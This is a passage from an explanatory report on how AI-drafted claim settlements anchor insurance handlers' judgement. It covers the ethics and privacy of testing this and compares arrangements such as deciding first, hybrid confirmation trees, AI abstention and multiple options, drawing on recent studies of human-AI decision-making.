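Giving handlers a false figure requires some deception, so the test should be limited to closed claims, where nobody is waiting for money. Mickelberg and colleagues gave their participants an information sheet that a university ethics office had approved, asked for consent and explained the experiment afterwards. The insurer could reduce the deception by taking the £30,000 from a real claim in another file, which would make the withdrawal notice true.

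Quality checks on ordinary work may not need study-specific consent. The university's review board decided that the pilot by Taylor and colleagues was not human subjects research, so the team didn't need such consent. But the team reviewed and counted edits to drafts that doctors were using anyway, and an insurer can't assume that a board would decide the same about a check that misleads the insurer's staff.

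Hiding drafts from handlers on live claims can affect people who never agreed to take part. If the agent is good at finding missed invoices, some claimants will get less because the software hid their draft. A second employee could check each hidden draft for missed losses before the insurer pays, and tell the handler only after the handler has recorded a figure. Hiding drafts is easiest to justify while the insurer doesn't know whether the drafts help, and becomes harder to justify as evidence comes in.

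The logs contain personal information. A handler's override rate records their judgement, and handlers who expect managers to use it against them will change how often they override drafts to make the rate look better. Publishing only group results helps, although in an office of fifty the "new recruits" group might contain only two people. Hidden drafts also contain claimants' medical details, which the agent has processed for a document the handler will never use.

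Measuring whether handlers have put the £30,000 out of their minds can make another result worse, because the insurer has to keep the draft, the notice and every figure the handlers gave, at least until it has analysed the results.

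## Ways of presenting drafts that preserve independent judgement

The insurer would have less influence from the draft to measure and undo if the handler formed a view of the claim without it. Four arrangements allow this to different degrees.

| Arrangement | When the handler sees the £30,000 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The handler decides first | After entering a figure | Extra time, and a handler who may resist good advice |
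| Handler and agent judge separately, and a rule combines their answers | Never, or only after the decision | A second handler when the answers differ |
| The agent withholds drafts it is unsure of | Only when the agent is fairly confident | No help on the hardest claims |
| The agent lists several options | At once, next to other figures | More to read, and little protection from a bad list |

### Deciding before reading the draft

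In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters where a website puts an AI summary. They showed 278 people four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Everyone read the seller's description first. Half then read Amazon's AI summary of the customer reviews and then four actual reviews, while the other half read the reviews before the summary. The researchers prepared a positive and a negative version of each summary. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

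A summary shown before the reviews moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in its direction, compared with about 0.4 points for one shown afterwards. The reviews had about the same effect in either order. In about 28% of cases, people misjudged what had influenced them, ranking the reviews as more helpful although the summary had moved them further.

Some of this is sensible, because someone who has just read the reviews learns little from a summary of them, so it should move them less. The study also measured how far each source moved people when it appeared, which doesn't show that reading the summary first changed their final opinions. When the reviews contradicted the summary, people moved towards the reviews. A handler who reads the draft first may likewise revise their opinion, but only if they then read the claim papers.

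Order also matters when the number is useless, because people stay closer to it if they see it first. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) gave 289 people background information and an anchor that was clearly too high or too low. One question, taken from Tversky and Kahneman, was about African countries in the UN. The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so repeating the anchor scored 0. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came before the background information and 0.68 when it came after. The exact size of the difference is uncertain, because the published effect size is 0.52 standard deviations but these averages imply about 0.8.

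Reading the papers first should therefore weaken the influence of the £30,000. The handler could also write down a figure before opening the draft, but this may make them harder to persuade. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people gave an answer and rated their confidence before they saw an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching, after allowing for which answers were right. The analysis was exploratory and didn't include people who saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show that committing to an answer caused the resistance.

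Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, who worked through written cases based on real patients. Doctors who consulted an AI from the start scored 85% on average, and those who answered alone before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering alone first added about a minute to cases that took more than ten minutes, or a minute and a half excluding doctors who did not follow the instructions.

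Deciding first took little extra time but didn't produce better answers. Its advantage is the record it leaves of the doctors' unaided answers, which scored 75% on the same scale. An insurer that later withdraws a draft would still have the handler's initial figure of £20,000.

The human and the AI each have to reach a judgement before seeing the other's. Doctors in the second group pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis wasn't independent of them. In the claims office, the agent should finish its draft before the handler's figure appears in any file the agent can read.

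### Combining separate judgements

A stricter arrangement keeps the draft from the handler until the claim is decided. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call their version the hybrid confirmation tree. For a question with two possible answers, such as whether the policy covers an accident, it would work like this:

1. A handler answers from the papers alone.
2. The agent answers without seeing the handler's answer.
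3. If the two agree, their answer stands.
4. If they disagree, a second handler, who has seen neither answer, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues tested this on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. In all ten, the tree was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled improvement of 4.45 points. Depending on the dataset, about a fifth to a half of cases needed a second person.

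The cases where the first person and the AI disagreed, about a third of the total, explain this result. The table applies the researchers' average rates to 100 cases.

| How people resolve the disagreement | AI right, person wrong (21 cases) | AI wrong, person right (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person sees the AI's advice and decides | About 7 | About 10 | About 17.5 |
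| A second person breaks the tie | About 15 | About 6 | About 21 |
| Everyone copies the AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People who saw the advice had two problems. They could hardly tell good advice from bad, since they adopted 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of incorrect opposing advice. Psychologists measure this ability with d′, the difference between the two rates after converting each to standard deviations on a bell curve:

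d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) ≈ 0.43

Someone who could not tell good advice from bad would score 0. Someone who adopted 84% of the good advice and 16% of the bad would score about 2.

They also relied on the AI too little, switching to its answer in only about 29% of disagreements even though it was right in about 62% of them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a similar imbalance among experts answering questions with an AI. They missed a chance to benefit from it 3.9% of the time and were misled by it 1.7% of the time.

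A tie-breaker has to judge only the case, not the advice. That is a disadvantage when the AI is wrong, because people working alone often make the same mistakes as the AI. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, while people who had already reached the right answer kept it 80% of the time.

Going by the averages in the table, copying the AI (last row) would have been as accurate as using the tree and would not have needed a second person. Some of the tree's gain over the advised readers may also come from the extra person rather than from independence, since the advised readers could not call on anyone else. Berger and colleagues only simulated the tree, by pairing the answers of people who had each worked alone. A real tie-breaker who knows that a colleague and the agent disagree might behave differently.

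Settlement figures need a different rule because two figures rarely match exactly. If the handler's and the agent's figures are within £2,000 of each other, the insurer could accept the average. Otherwise, it could ask a second handler for a figure and take the middle of the three. For example, if the first handler proposes £20,000, the agent £30,000 and the second handler £21,000, the settlement would be £21,000.

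This rule makes the draft much easier to undo. If the insurer discovers before paying that the agent counted a loss twice, it can remove the £30,000 and recalculate from the two human figures. The draft hasn't influenced those figures, because neither handler has seen it.

### Withholding advice when unsure

An agent could instead show its drafts only when it is fairly confident. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how this changes people's response to the advice they do get. In the study, 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and answered before and after the AI responded. One group always received advice, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two, where the researchers counted how often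 people switched to the AI's choice.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, by their own rating | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Non-experts | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

"Experts" and non-experts responded significantly differently, though the fall among non-experts could be due to chance. The "experts" were the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, whether or not they had any qualifications. Participants' actual accuracy did not explain the pattern.

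Sometimes withholding advice seems to have kept the experts from losing interest. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% in the group that always got advice and rose from 61% to 67% in the group that sometimes got none. Experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice. Wolczynski and colleagues propose that this lower effort explains the difference in acceptance, but in their analysis it accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points.

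The AI withheld advice at random, not when it was unsure, and all the advice it gave was sound. The experiment therefore isolates how people react to gaps in the advice, but doesn't show how well an agent can recognise its own mistakes. An agent that is confident in a draft that double-counts a loss will still show it.

If an insurer withheld drafts for difficult claims, handlers would value those claims independently, but experienced handlers might then follow the remaining drafts more. That would help if the remaining drafts were better, but it would do harm if they shared an error. The insurer also couldn't use the claims without drafts as a comparison group, because they would be more difficult than the rest.

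### Offering several options without a recommendation

Like Karnofsky's tool, a claims agent could list £20,000, £25,000 and £30,000 with the assumptions behind each, and leave the choice to the handler.

The evidence for showing people more than one option is thin and not very encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This made people much more accurate than they were without help on the 46 questions the AI got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong. The second option evidently did little to help people reject a wrong first answer. A list can also leave out the right answer, and a handler choosing between £25,000 and £30,000 may never think of £20,000.

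An unranked list of options might do better, but the experiment didn't test one. Adding more advisers is another possibility, but *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) treats pressure to conform as a drawback to weigh against accuracy when several AIs advise one person.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* also tested splitting a question into parts that people answered without seeing the AI's answers. This did not produce the same gap between questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. The agent could ask the handler whether invoices 7 and 12 are for the same treatment, or list the invoices it found and hide the total until the handler has entered one. The handler would still learn of an invoice they might have missed, without seeing the £30,000. But the agent could still steer the handler's attention by choosing the questions.

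### When the AI is much more accurate

All of these arrangements reduce the draft's influence, which is harmful when the draft is much better than the handler's own judgement. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), a diagnostic system was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. If these physicians decided alone, they would misdiagnose 47 more of every 100 such patients than if they always used the system's answer.

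Combining the answers would not recover most of that loss. Let h be the chance that a person is right and s the chance that the AI is right. If everyone's errors are independent and all the people are equally accurate, the confirmation tree is right with probability

hs + h²(1 − s) + h(1 − h)s

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees.

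| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Tree, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging book reviews as positive or negative | 88% | 84% | About 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | About 69% |
| Very hard diagnoses | 36% | 83% | About 51% |

The first two rows use accuracies from Berger and colleagues. People and the AI catch some of each other's mistakes when they are similarly accurate, but a human tie-breaker mostly adds errors when people are close to guessing. Hotel reviews were also the only task on which the tree did worse than showing people advice with explanations.

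The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes two possible answers and a diagnosis has many. A tie-breaker choosing between two named diagnoses would probably be right more than 36% of the time. The comparison with physicians is also limited because they worked alone, while specialists or teams usually handle such cases, as Sizov (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. On more typical emergency cases, Microsoft AI reports a smaller gap, 80% against 47%.

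For a patient with a rare disease, getting the right diagnosis matters more than whether the doctor reached it independently. Where an AI has such a lead on real cases, the hospital should show its answer promptly and make it easy to accept. The hospital still needs some unaided judgements to find out whether the lead lasts. It could get them by asking doctors to decide first in a random 2% of cases and then showing them the AI's answer. Even if every doctor ignored that answer, there would be on average only about one fewer correct diagnosis per 100 patients.

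The insurer should therefore measure how accurate its handlers and its agent are before choosing an arrangement. If they are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, separate judgements are worth paying for. If the agent is far more accurate, separate judgements are mainly useful as a check on a small sample of cases.

### Which drafts need extra care

Requiring a manager to approve every draft before the handler reads it doesn't by itself preserve independent judgement, because the manager could anchor on the £30,000 figure. The handler would then receive the same figure with a manager's approval, which makes it harder to override. Prior approval helps when the approver does something the handler won't, such as adding up the invoices or valuing the claim before opening the draft.

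Most drafts, such as a letter asking for a missing payslip, don't justify that work. Four features make extra care more worthwhile.

Handlers can't easily check some drafts, such as those that propose an award for pain and suffering or those where the agent may have left out a policy exclusion. For these drafts, the handler should record their own figure or list of issues before reading.

If a draft goes to all fifty handlers, nobody is left who can value the claim afresh. Keeping two or three handlers off the mailing list takes almost no effort and means someone can still value the claim without having seen the draft.

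Drafts that judge a particular person also deserve more care, because a mistake would harm that person, who may never see the draft. Unfavourable descriptions may be especially influential. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a negative summary shown first moved attitudes by about 1.5 points, and a positive one by about 0.3. Participants may have had less room to move upwards after reading the seller's description, and the experiment measured attitudes to products rather than people. Still, a handler should read a claimant's own account before an agent's summary of why the claimant seems unreliable.

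Finally, a draft may arrive just before a deadline, when the reader has little time to check it and the insurer has little time to withdraw it. In a second experiment by Wu and colleagues, with 175 people, the extra influence of an early anchor grew when participants had to remember a six-digit number instead of a two-digit one. A rushed handler may have similarly little attention to spare. But deadlines also make it harder to protect independent judgement, since a late offer can hurt the claimant. A less harmful remedy is to have the agent finish its draft earlier, or to send only the list of invoices when time is short.

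The features matter more in combination. Suppose an agent has drafted a memo accusing a claimant of fraud, based on a pattern nobody can easily check, and is about to send it to three departments on the morning of a hearing. The insurer should hold the memo until a handler has reviewed the papers without seeing it, even if that means asking for a postponement.
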